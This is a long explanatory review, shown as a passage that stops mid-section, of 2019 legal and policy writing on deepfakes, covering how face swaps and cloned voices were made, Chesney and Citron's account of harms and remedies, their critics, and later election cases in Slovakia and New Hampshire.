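# The 2019 legal and policy literature on deepfakes and democratic discourse

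## What deepfakes were in 2019 and who wrote about them

A deepfake is audio, video or an image, made or altered with machine learning, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Machine learning here means software that picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The word "deepfake" dates from late 2017, when it referred to pornography with a celebrity's face swapped in. By the end of 2019 it covered much more, and lawyers and policy researchers, most of them American, were writing about how convincing fakes would affect elections, public debate, reputations and courtroom evidence, and what the law could do about it.

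The central text is Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron's *Deep Fakes* (2019), a long article in the California Law Review. Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, co-founded the national security site Lawfare. Citron, also a law professor, had written a book on online abuse. They extended the term "deepfake" to any highly realistic digital forgery in images, video or audio, so it covered several techniques that worked quite differently.

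### How the fakes were made

Face swaps were the first kind of deepfake. No scientific paper had presented the method, so Afchar, Nozick and colleagues (2018) had to describe it themselves in *MesoNet* before they could test ways of detecting it.

Its main part is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts). An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. In the original version, each picture was 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers, and the code was 1,024 numbers long. Training compares the rebuilt face with the real one and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference.

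To swap faces, the maker gathered pictures of two people, A and B, and trained an autoencoder on each. The two autoencoders shared an encoder, $E$, but had separate decoders, $D_A$ and $D_B$. An encoder trained on both people tends to record what any face has, such as lighting, position and expression, while each decoder learns the features of its own person. The maker then took a video of A and passed the face $x$ in every frame through the shared encoder and B's decoder, computing $D_B(E(x))$. This produced B's face with A's expression, which the software merged back into the frame.

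If something passed in front of the face, the resulting frame could have a blurred patch or a doubled outline. The whole face also tended to look soft because the code was too short to hold fine detail, but a longer code let A's features show through. Training took several days on ordinary processors, and the trained networks worked only for that pair of people.

Chesney and Citron put more weight on a different design, the generative adversarial network or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). It sets two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into a fake sample, say a picture of a face. The discriminator looks at real samples and fakes and estimates, for each one, the probability that it is real. The inventors compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. In the notation of the later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*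 (2017), $G(z)$ is the fake that the generator makes from noise $z$, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate. The discriminator trains to push $D(G(z))$ towards 0, the generator to push it towards 1. Written out in full, with $x$ for a real sample, the contest is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

As the discriminator gets better at catching fakes, the generator has to produce better ones. Chesney and Citron were sure that this would lead to increasingly convincing deepfakes. In 2019, though, the people making them in quantity mostly used something cruder. *Celeb-DF* (2019), which presented a collection of test videos for detection research, named the simple autoencoder method as the "tool of choice", available in free programs such as FakeApp and DeepFaceLab. Most of the sophisticated research methods had not yet reached software that anyone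 could use. (The line is not perfectly clean: one of the free programs, faceswap-GAN, bolted a discriminator onto the autoencoder to make the result more realistic.)

A lip-sync video changes only the mouth in footage of a real person. Chesney and Citron's example is *Synthesizing Obama* (2017), by Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman of the University of Washington. They trained a neural network on 17 hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses, nearly two million frames, to match sounds to mouth shapes, which were recorded as 18 points around the lips. People often open their mouths before they speak, so the researchers delayed the network's output by 200 milliseconds to let it use the audio that followed each mouth shape.

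The system computed mouth shapes from a soundtrack, generated realistic lips, teeth and chin to match, and laid them over an existing video of Obama. It also adjusted the video's timing so that his head stopped moving when the speech paused. The eyes, torso and background came from the existing video, and the soundtracks were recordings of Obama's own voice. Anyone who wanted to make a politician appear to say something new still needed an impersonator or a cloned voice.

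Older methods faked a voice by cutting a large library of someone's speech into fragments and reordering them. By 2018, systems such as Google DeepMind's WaveNet and Baidu's Deep Voice generated the sound itself. WaveNet predicts each tiny step of the sound wave from the steps before it, the text and the speaker's identity. After training on enough of one person's speech, such a system can read new text in something like that person's voice. The startup Lyrebird advertised its version with short clips in which imitations of Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton praised the technology.

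Face-swapping methods have improved a lot since then. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, that the most realistic swaps come from diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a picture step by step. They also report that many methods no longer need new training for each pair of faces. They test on 4K video, whereas the 2017 tool worked on faces 64 pixels wide.

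### From a Reddit forum to 14,678 videos

On 2 November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name for putting female celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. *The State of Deepfakes*, a 2019 report by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues for the Amsterdam company Deeptrace, gives that date. In December 2017 Samantha Cole, a reporter for VICE's technology site Motherboard, tracked the user down and published the first in-depth article on the subject, as Cole recalls in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*.

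At that point the method was still too difficult for most amateurs. A different Reddit user solved this with FakeApp, a desktop program that did the technical work. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* dates its release to early January 2018, while Cole dates it to the middle of the month. On 25 January The Next Web (2018) put the community at 15,000 members, and Chesney and Citron report that the forum had more than 100,000 users before it closed. Reddit removed it on 7 February, three months after it opened.

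By then the closure could do little, because the forum's founder had given the code away and other programmers kept improving it in public. In the summer of 2019, Ajder and colleagues found 20 forums and communities for making deepfakes. The 13 that disclosed their membership had 95,791 members in total, though some people no doubt belonged to more than one.

Chesney and Citron had predicted this. They argued that a dangerous technology spreads slowly if it depends on something scarce and tangible, as nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Deepfakes depend on knowledge and pictures, and the researchers who hold the knowledge have every incentive to publish it. They cite a New York Times reporter who fed FakeApp 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and got a semi-realistic video. The reporter needed help from someone with experience to make a realistic one with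 the television host Jimmy Kimmel. That seems a fair picture of 2018, when almost anyone could make a poor fake but making a good one took skill.

A year later, people could pay for deepfakes. One website required 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing, and prices on such sites started at $2.99 a video. Individual sellers charged $30 for a face swap and $10 for 50 words of cloned speech.

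In September 2019, Ajder and colleagues reported finding 14,678 deepfake videos online, up 84% from 7,964 in December 2018. They rounded the increase up to "almost 100%". Pornography made up 96% of the total. Nearly all of it was on nine websites dedicated to it, and the top four had drawn more than 134 million views. Every person they identified in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman, and almost all were actresses or musicians. On the YouTube deepfake channels they examined, most of the subjects were men, and 12% were politicians.

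These figures turn up throughout the later debate. Deeptrace, which produced them, sold deepfake detection, so it stood to gain from a growing problem. Its researchers searched English-language sources for videos labelled "deepfake", and on YouTube they counted the output of channels that specialised in them. Their count may include some fakes made without machine learning, from two of the pornographic sites. More important, somebody who wants a forged video to pass as real does not label it a deepfake. The count is therefore good evidence of what people were making openly in 2019, namely sexual images of women without their consent, but it would have missed any political forgery that succeeded.

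### Chesney and Citron's article

Chesney and Citron had a complete draft of *Deep Fakes* more than a year before that count. According to the record on SSRN, a site where academics circulate papers ahead of publication, they dated the draft 14 July 2018 and posted it a week later (Chesney and Citron 2018). They last revised it on 17 December 2019, the month the California Law Review published it. Several other scholars responded to the article during the roughly seventeen months before it was in print.

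The article describes some good uses for deepfakes. A deepfake of a historical figure could lecture to a class, satirists could mock a president, and a person who has lost their speech to ALS, a disease that paralyses the muscles, could talk in their own voice again. But most of the article is about harms, grouped by who suffers them.

Chesney and Citron expect deepfakes to harm individuals and companies through exploitation and sabotage. Exploitation takes something from the victim, as when a blackmailer demands money to keep a fake private or a stranger puts a woman's face into a sex video. Sabotage ruins the victim's prospects. For example, a rival could release a compromising fake of a top young athlete just as the professional draft begins. Cautious teams would pick someone else, and proof the next day that the video was false would not give the athlete the place back. Chesney and Citron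 call events like drafts and elections decisional chokepoints, short periods in which people make an irreversible decision, so a correction can come too late.

"Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security," by Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, lists nine harms to society. The first eight are the distortion of democratic debate, the manipulation of elections, lost trust in institutions, deeper social divisions, danger to public safety, and damage to diplomacy, national security and journalism. Chesney and Citron illustrate most of these with scenarios, such as a fake video in which officials announce a missile strike on Los Angeles. The ninth is what they call the liar's dividend. Once people know that recordings can be faked, someone caught on a real one can call it a fake. They consider this harm different in kind because it requires no forgery.

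In 2018 nearly all of this was a forecast based on analogy. Chesney and Citron's article opens with an altered picture that appeared to show Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. The original showed González tearing up a shooting target. The fake was poor and journalists debunked it quickly, but many people believed it. Chesney and Citron use this case to reason about what a good fake might do.

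They then reviewed five types of remedy, starting with technology. Software that spots fakes quickly and reliably would solve much of the problem, but they judged that detection was falling behind forgery and saw no sign that this would change soon.

Chesney and Citron turn next to law, which gets the most space. They oppose a flat ban on deepfakes because it would catch satire and harmless editing, and they doubt that it would survive in court. They read a 2012 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Alvarez*, as requiring strict scrutiny for laws against falsehoods about politics. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test in American law, a restriction on speech must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. On their reading, this test would allow only narrow laws against particular harmful fakes.

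Victims can sue for defamation, but they must first find the maker, who may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. A public figure must also prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suing the platform is difficult because Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Chesney and Citron would make that protection conditional on reasonable precautions. Criminal law already covers some deepfakes, for instance through statutes on stalking and impersonation, but the police have a weak record on online abuse.

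Administrative remedies look even weaker. The paper considers three federal agencies, which oversee trade, communications and elections, and finds that each has little authority over a fake that is not an advertisement or a broadcast. Coercive measures range from economic sanctions to covert action and military force, and are meant for makers of deepfakes whom American courts cannot reach, especially foreign governments.

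The last group of responses comes from the market. Chesney and Citron expect companies to sell "immutable life logs", tamper-proof and continuous records of a person's movements and words, which could disprove a fake but would reduce privacy to an alarming degree. They also think that the platforms' own rules on what users may post could matter more than any other response.

The authors do not think the five would be enough, even together. They say at the start that they offer "no silver-bullet solutions", and they concede at the end that the problem "to a considerable degree would still remain" even with their recommendations in force.

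### The other authors

The first organised response came on 1 February 2019, when the Maryland Law Review held a symposium on deepfakes. In *21st Century-Style Truth Decay*, their foreword to the papers, Chesney and Citron (2019) recall that the review's editors chose the topic in the spring of 2018, after hearing about the work in progress. According to the symposium announcement, *Truth Decay* (2019), it would "soon" be impossible to know whether to trust one's eyes and ears.

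Two of the symposium papers matter most for what followed, and all four authors sat on the privacy panel. Mary Anne Franks and Ari Waldman asked whether free speech is a good reason to leave deepfakes unregulated, given how sexual deepfakes drive women out of public life. Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog asked whether deepfakes might do some good if alarm about them pushed people to repair journalism, education and democratic institutions that were already in trouble.

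Two other law professors took on narrower questions. Marc Blitz asked in the Oklahoma Law Review where the First Amendment, the free speech clause of the US Constitution, lets the government draw the line between protected lies and forgeries it may restrict. Rebecca Delfino asked in the Fordham Law Review whether Congress should make pornographic deepfakes a federal crime.

The people writing about deepfakes formed a fairly small circle. Chesney and Citron thank Franks, Silbey, Hartzog and Blitz for their suggestions, and Citron moderated the privacy panel. Citron also testified before the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019, at a hearing on deepfakes and other manipulated media. Three weeks earlier, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had spread widely on social media. Someone had slowed it down so that she seemed to slur her words, an edit that doesn't require machine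 learning.

The strongest doubts about the alarm over deepfakes came from outside the law schools. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan, writing for the research institute Data & Society in September 2019, asked how much of the danger depended on machine learning when "cheap fakes" like the Pelosi video were so easy to make. Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, asked whether the public would be fooled for long or would learn to distrust video, as earlier generations had learned to distrust photographs that could be doctored.

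## How a fake recording was expected to damage elections and public debate

A forged video can affect an election only if enough people see it, believe it and act differently because of it. Chesney and Citron's forecast depends on a series of such steps, and their critics disputed different ones.

### From the forger to the voter

In *Deep Fakes*, the expected harm begins with a fake that costs little to make and almost nothing to distribute. In the early 1990s, a handful of broadcasters and publishers in most countries decided what a national audience saw. By 2018, anyone could post a video, and platforms did little to check whether it was accurate.

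Chesney and Citron expect information cascades to help fakes spread. In a cascade, people stop relying on what they know themselves and go by what they assume others have already established. If ten friends share a video of a senator taking a bribe, an eleventh may count this as ten people vouching for it, even if none of them checked. Each share makes the video look better supported, and after enough shares, newspapers and television may cover it too.

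People also like to pass on what is negative and new. The evidence comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), in which Vosoughi, Roy and Aral studied about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. One story could start several chains. About 3 million people had passed on the stories, and six fact-checking organisations had investigated them. Chesney and Citron cited three results from the study. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story, even after allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them. Falsehoods reached people ten times faster. Bots spread true and false stories at the same rate, so the difference came from humans.

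The "ten times" figure is a slip. Vosoughi and colleagues found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Their tenfold figure concerns depth, the number of retweets between a reader and the original post. Falsehoods reached a depth of 19 nearly ten times faster than true stories reached a depth of ten. The slip barely affects the argument. A bigger limitation is that the sample includes only stories that fact-checkers chose to check, which leaves out the large amount of ordinary news that nobody doubted. The study also combined text, photos and links, and Chesney and Citron themselves inferred that its findings apply to forged video.

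To explore why false rumours spread more than true ones, Vosoughi and colleagues compared both with a sample of what users had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days. The false rumours were more novel, meaning they differed more from that sample, and drew replies expressing more surprise and disgust. The researchers did not claim that novelty caused the sharing.

In a later reanalysis, *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, and the differences in how they spread almost disappeared. Falsehoods seem to spread much like true stories, except that each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on. This fits Chesney and Citron's account of why fakes spread. It is bad news for platforms, though, because unusually long chains of sharing could have served as a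 warning sign if they had been typical of fake news, as Ugander explained in Stanford News (2021).

Filter bubbles are the last factor in how fakes spread. People share what they agree with, their friends tend to agree with them, and the platforms' software promotes what friends have shared. Chesney and Citron cite research by Andrew Guess and colleagues on the 2016 American election, which found that people who read a fake news story almost never read a fact-check that might have corrected it. Their footnotes include a finding from the same research that fits their argument less well, which is that 10% of the public accounted for most of the fake news reading.

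A fake recording that people believed was expected to do harm in two ways. It could change votes, and it could leave public debate without shared facts, with each camp relying on its own recordings and the two sides arguing about whether something happened instead of what to do about it. Chesney and Citron use filter bubbles to support both predictions, but they support the second much better. To change a vote, a fake has to reach somebody who might otherwise have supported its target, and a filter bubble mostly shows it to people who already dislike the target. Filter bubbles can still keep the two sides divided over facts, since people who never see a correction can go on believing a fake for years.

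### Decisional chokepoints

A politician can normally answer a lie. The decisional chokepoint is Chesney and Citron's explanation of how a fake could work anyway. The forger has to release it early enough for people to see it and too late for the victim to discredit it. If $T$ is the time left before the decision, the attack needs

$$t_{\text{spread}} < T < t_{\text{rebuttal}}.$$

Their first case, the athlete in the professional draft, is based on a real event. Just before the 2016 American football draft, someone released a video of a leading prospect, Laremy Tunsil, smoking marijuana through a gas mask. Tunsil may have lost as much as $16 million as teams picked other players. The video was genuine, so the case shows how much a badly timed recording can cost someone, but not whether a forgery would have convinced the teams.

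Their second case is a damaging fake released on the eve of an election. They treat it as the same problem as a fake released before a sports draft, but an election is harder to sway. A few dozen people make the decisions in a draft, each with a lot of money at stake and other good players to choose from, so mere suspicion can make them pick someone else even if they don't believe the video. To change an election result, a fake would have to change the minds of thousands of people, many of whom have been loyal to one party for decades.

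The closest thing to a real example available in 2018 was the attack on Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France. Jeangène Vilmer's *The "Macron Leaks" Operation* (2019), a post-mortem for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a campaign of rumours and forged documents followed by a hack and a leak. On Friday 5 May 2017, two days before the run-off against Marine Le Pen, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted links to 15 gigabytes of stolen data, including 21,075 emails by Jeangène Vilmer's count. Snopes (2017) reported that the timing seemed designed to exploit a 44-hour legal ban on news coverage of the campaigns.

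Chesney and Citron attribute the 2017 hack and leak against Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign to Russia and give several reasons why it failed. The attackers were easy to trace, the documents were dull even after some doctoring, and Macron's staff had planted false files in their own system to confuse thieves. The attackers also released the documents too early, which gave Macron's team and the press enough time to point out the flaws. Chesney and Citron call it a bullet dodged. They suggest that next time the attackers could wait until the polls open and release a convincing fake video of the candidate saying something shocking.

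The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, drew nearly the opposite lesson about timing in *Successfully Countering Russian Electoral Interference*. It argued that the release left Macron little time to respond but also left the attackers too little time to spread the material. Both accounts could be right, which would be a problem for the theory, because there is no good moment to release a fake that takes longer to spread than to rebut. A short, shocking video would presumably spread faster than thousands of emails, which is the best reason to think that a deepfake would have been more effective.

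Macron won by 32 points, according to the Atlantic Council's *How to weather a hack*. The leak would have had to switch more than 16% of all votes cast from Macron to his opponent to reverse that result, so its failure is very weak evidence of what a fake could do in a close race.

Chesney and Citron predicted that, in close races, well-executed and well-timed fakes "are bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", and will more often at least make the winner look illegitimate. Because the first prediction has no deadline and covers every election, it could be right even if almost every political deepfake failed. If each of 100 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%.

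### How many votes a fake would have to change

An invented example shows how much each step has to deliver. Two candidates share 1,000,000 votes, and the leader is ahead by one point, 505,000 to 495,000. Every voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a fake about the leader has to switch more than 5,000 votes. Suppose it reaches 300,000 voters and 15% of them believe it, which makes 45,000 believers. If $w$ is the share of believers who switch, the fake changes the result when

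$$300{,}000 \times 0.15 \times w > 5{,}000, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > 11.1\%.$$

So more than one in nine of the 45,000 believers would have to switch sides. Even that figure favors the forger, because it assumes that all of them had planned to vote for the leader, and people most readily believe bad things about politicians they already oppose. If only a quarter of the believers were the leader's supporters, more than 44% of those 11,250 people would have to switch. A supporter who stays home reduces the leader's margin by only half as much as one who switches, so the forger would need more than 10,000 of them to stay home.

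The effect depends most on the margin. If the lead is a tenth of a point, 500 switched votes produce a tie, which is about 1.1% of the 45,000 people who originally believed the fake. Erasing Macron's lead would take over 160,000 switches, more than three times the number of people who believed it.

Chesney and Citron's argument amounts to saying that the 300,000 and the 15% can both be high when a fake is lurid, realistic and well timed, and that someone will eventually try it in a race with a tiny margin. The concentration of fake news reading in a tenth of the public is a reason to doubt the first number, or at least to doubt that the 300,000 would include many undecided voters. (Belief may not be strictly necessary, either: Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are*, fake, reports an experiment in which support fell even among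 viewers who suspected a forgery.)

### Cheap fakes and the Pelosi video

Britt Paris and Joan Donovan doubted that machine learning made much difference to these numbers. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), they introduced the term "cheap fake" for a misleading recording made with ordinary software or none. A forger can slow footage down or speed it up, hire a lookalike, or relabel a real video as showing another event. Relabelling is particularly hard for forensic software to catch because nobody has altered the picture. Paris and Donovan describe how a video passed off as evidence of child kidnapping helped set off deadly violence in rural India.

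If they are right, a cheap fake could reach the same 300,000 voters and convince the same 15%, so a deepfake would matter only to the extent that it reached more voters or convinced more of them.

The slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi that began to circulate on Facebook on 23 May 2019 was a good test of how a fake recording might damage public debate. The edit was crude, and the Washington Post exposed it the same day. Hours later Rudy Giuliani, an adviser to President Trump, shared it anyway and asked what was wrong with Pelosi. Trump then posted a different video, a Fox show's montage of Pelosi's stumbles. Good Morning America reported that one copy of the slowed video had passed 2.5 million views on Facebook. Facebook reduced the video's distribution but left it up.

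Chesney and Citron, writing with Lawfare editor Quinta Jurecic, conceded in *About That Pelosi Video* (2019) that it would be a mistake to think only a deepfake could seriously harm democracy. The habits of sharing and believing that had worried them about deepfakes also applied to cheap fakes. The article also reports that, according to Twitter co-founder Biz Stone, only 300 people on Twitter had watched the doctored video before the press began to report on it. This complicates their account of how falsehoods spread, because journalists and politicians, not ordinary users, made the video famous on Twitter.

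These figures do not measure how many viewers believed the video or changed their vote because of it. The episode does show that a fake made without machine learning can reach millions of people, and that a prompt, accurate correction in a major newspaper may not stop it.

There is still a reasonable case that deepfakes add to the danger of simpler fakes. The Post could expose the Pelosi video quickly because it had the original speech for comparison, and the real picture of Emma González was already in circulation when the fake appeared. A deepfake of a private conversation that never took place has no original. Machine learning may therefore help less by persuading people than by delaying the rebuttal, and delay is what matters at a chokepoint.

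Later evidence on persuasion favours Paris and Donovan. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) found that fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician whether they were deepfakes or cheap fakes, but text-only fakes did not.

The other half of Paris and Donovan's argument is about power. A recording works as proof only if someone vouches for where it came from and explains what it shows, and courts, newspapers and the public accept that person's word. They argue that decisions about what counts as evidence have long protected people who were already powerful. They worry that panic over deepfakes will give even more authority to a small group of experts and technology companies, while women, people of colour and LGBTQ people have little say in what others accept as true about them.

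The Pelosi case supports this only in part. The video spread even though Pelosi was one of the most powerful people in the country and the Washington Post was there to correct the record. But its most prominent promoters were President Trump and his adviser Rudy Giuliani, who faced few consequences beyond Giuliani's deleted tweet and half-hearted apology.

On Paris and Donovan's view, most political fakes should continue to be cheap fakes rather than deepfakes, and better detection software should do little for people whom nobody believes in the first place. The first prediction held for at least one election. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* cites NPR reporting that deepfakes were largely absent from the 2020 presidential race because cheap fakes worked well enough. In August of that year, someone again slowed down a video of Pelosi.

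### Photoshop as a precedent

Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government, thought the public would learn to cope with deepfakes. His January 2019 essay for the website Techdirt begins in 1990, when Adobe released Photoshop and Newsweek published "When Photographs Lie". Newsweek feared that governments such as China's, which had tried to keep photographers away from the Beijing massacre the year before, would no longer need to worry about photographers. Almost thirty years later, people still used photographs as evidence.

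Westling argues that people went on believing photographs but paid more attention to who had published them. The first fakes were bad, and people laughed at them, but scandals followed. In June 1994 Time darkened O.J. Simpson's police photograph on its cover while Newsweek ran the unaltered version, and shops displayed the two magazines side by side. Arguments over retouched fashion models taught millions more people what the software could do. Publishers responded to protect their reputations. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times fired a photographer who had merged two pictures from Iraq.

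Westling expected the same to happen with video. In a written statement for the House Intelligence Committee's June 2019 hearing, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes*, he cited the Pelosi video as an example of this already happening. Chesney and Citron saw it as a lie that spread faster than its correction, but Westling thought the news coverage was teaching millions of people that a video can mislead them.

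Westling's statement also disputes the 15%. Chesney and Citron assume that realism makes people believe a fake. Westling argues that people go by whether they trust the person who shared it and whether it fits what they already think. After Trump's inauguration in 2017, real photographs failed to persuade many of his supporters, who insisted that the crowd was larger than the pictures showed. A lie may also persuade people without pictures. In one psychology experiment, almost 30% of the subjects came to "remember", fully or partly, an event that the researchers had made up and described to them. If belief depends so little on realism, making fakes more realistic shouldn't make people much more likely to believe them.

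Westling gives figures for the fake picture of González, the case that opens Chesney and Citron's article. The picture collected about 5,000 likes and shares before journalists debunked it, while a single tweet exposing it collected more than 350,000. But these figures don't show that the correction reached the people who had been fooled, and research by Guess and colleagues suggests that corrections often don't.

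One weakness of the Photoshop comparison is that the public took more than a decade to learn the lessons Westling describes, while a forger needs people to be unprepared for only a weekend. Westling accepts that people will get hurt while the public adjusts, and he asks Congress to shorten that period through public education instead of regulating the technology. He also acknowledges that phones and social media let far more people make and spread fakes than Photoshop did in the 1990s.

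His own account of belief raises a more serious problem. He expects people to protect themselves by judging a video's source, but he also says that on social media they treat whoever shared it as the source, and that this trust is easy to exploit. A voter who judges the source this way can still be fooled by a fake that a trusted cousin posted.

*Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?*, a conference paper from September 2019, objects that the alarm about deepfakes assumes one of two extremes, a public that believes every fake or one that dismisses every real recording. It predicts something in between, with people developing other ways to tell whether a video is reliable. If this is right, deepfakes should do less harm as people get used to them. Chesney and Citron would expect familiarity to bring a new problem, the liar's dividend.

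### Schools, journalism and representation

Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog accept most of the harms that Chesney and Citron list. In *The Upside of Deep Fakes* (2019), they argue that deepfakes mostly worsen existing problems in education, journalism and representative democracy, so fixing those problems would take away much of deepfakes' power. They hope that alarm about deepfakes will prompt those repairs.

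In the voting example, Silbey and Hartzog ask why 15% of viewers would believe the fake and why so many of them would never see a reliable correction. Better schools and a healthier press might lower both numbers, and might also help against cheap fakes and written lies. But these improvements would take far longer than an election campaign, too long to help a candidate who has to answer a forged video immediately.

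The prediction is that deepfakes will lose much of their force if the institutions recover, but may finally break those institutions if they don't. It is doubtful that a crisis would lead to repair, because the same weaknesses that let a fake spread, such as underfunded newsrooms and legislators who answer to a divided public, also make reform difficult.

Both scholars have since become much more pessimistic. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), a draft revised in June 2026, they turn from forged recordings to AI systems in general. They argue that these systems wear down the rule of law, universities, the press and civic life even when nobody misuses them, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. They warn that without rules to contain AI "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

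## What fake recordings have done in elections since 2019

In the invented race above, 15% of viewers believed the fake, and the forger needed some of them to switch their votes. Experiments have since measured fairly well how often people believe fakes. The effect of fakes on votes is much harder to study, because the evidence comes mostly from real campaigns, where nobody controls who sees what.

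### Who believes a fake

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an early experiment, *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, in 2020. They used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen reveals the comedian Jordan Peele doing the voice. In Britain, 2,005 people were randomly assigned to watch one of three versions: a four-second clip containing the insult, a 26-second clip without the reveal, or the full video with the reveal. The researchers then asked them whether Obama had ever called Trump the name used in the video.

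In Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment, about half of the participants correctly said no, a third did not know, and roughly one in six said yes. Leaving out the reveal that the clip was fake did little to increase the number who were fooled, but it made more people unsure. More than a third of those who saw a clip without the reveal answered "don't know", compared with a little over a quarter of those who saw the reveal. People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes are more likely to confuse people than to deceive them, and that the confusion lowers trust.

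The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The researchers randomly assigned which video each person watched, but they could not control who became uncertain, and people who already distrust the news may be quicker to answer "don't know". They also had no group that watched no video, so it is unclear how many people would have been unsure anyway.

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, was published in a journal in 2025 but reports experiments from 2020. The researchers worked with an impersonator and a commercial partner to make videos of invented scandals involving Senator Elizabeth Warren, which they placed in a mock news feed. Of the 5,750 Americans in the sample, some saw a scandal as video, while others heard it as audio or read it as text. A little over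 40% of those who saw the video believed that the scandal had happened, as did about the same share of those who heard the audio or read the text.

The Obama deepfake deceived one in six viewers and the Warren deepfake two in five, most likely because of what each showed, since the technology was the same. Obama swearing at Trump on camera would have been world news, and many British viewers could have realized that they would have heard about it. A minor embarrassment for Warren is easier to believe. This supports Jeffrey Westling's view that people judge a recording largely by whether it fits what they already think.

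Neither percentage is a good estimate for a fake made in 2026, because BuzzFeed used free face-swapping software from 2018 and the Warren videos predate the diffusion models that now produce the most realistic swaps. Cloned voices have also become hard to detect. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

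Still, even a perfect fake can be no more convincing than real footage. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested how much real footage adds in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), in which 7,609 Americans either watched political messages or read transcripts. Video made people more confident that the speaker had really said the words, but it changed their opinions only slightly more than text did. However, these messages were mostly arguments, whose persuasiveness doesn't depend on who makes them. A scandal depends entirely on whether it happened, so video ought to help more there, as it did in Dan's experiment.

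Labels lower belief in fake videos to some extent, but Petrova found in a 2026 experiment that viewers can know a video is fake and still think less of the person in it. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky report a similar result in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026). In three experiments, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many of those who received a warning, and said they believed it, still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

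In a 2024 experiment, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University put AI labels on ads for fictional candidates. Viewers gave lower ratings to the candidate who ran a labeled ad, especially if it was an attack ad. This gives campaigns a reason to leave labels off where the law allows.

### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland

The Slovak election of September 2023 came closest to the attack that Chesney and Citron had described. On 28 September, two days before the vote, an audio recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of manipulation. The recording spread at a decisional chokepoint, with little time left to disprove it before people voted. A legal ban on campaigning just before the vote made it harder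 to reply, and there was no original recording to compare it with.

Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's Smer by 18% to 23%. There is little evidence that the recording decided the result, though commentators around the world soon described the election as the first that a deepfake had swung. The gap was about 148,000 votes, so to cost Progressive Slovakia first place, the recording would have had to make about 74,000 people switch directly from it to Smer, or about twice as many stay at home or choose another party. Exit polls that put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead made the result look like a sudden swing, but they questioned people after the recording came out, so their error can't measure the recording's effect.

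In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik challenge that story more broadly. They argue that Slovakia had unusually low trust in institutions and that prominent politicians had been spreading pro-Russian falsehoods for years, so the recording reached an audience already inclined to believe it. This doesn't prove that the fake had no effect. Nobody has survey data on who heard it before voting, so the size of any effect will probably never be known.

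The New Hampshire case involved a much smaller audience. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had been working for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer said he wanted to warn the country about AI. The resulting penalties were far larger than the $150 fee. Biden won easily even though supporters had to write in his name.

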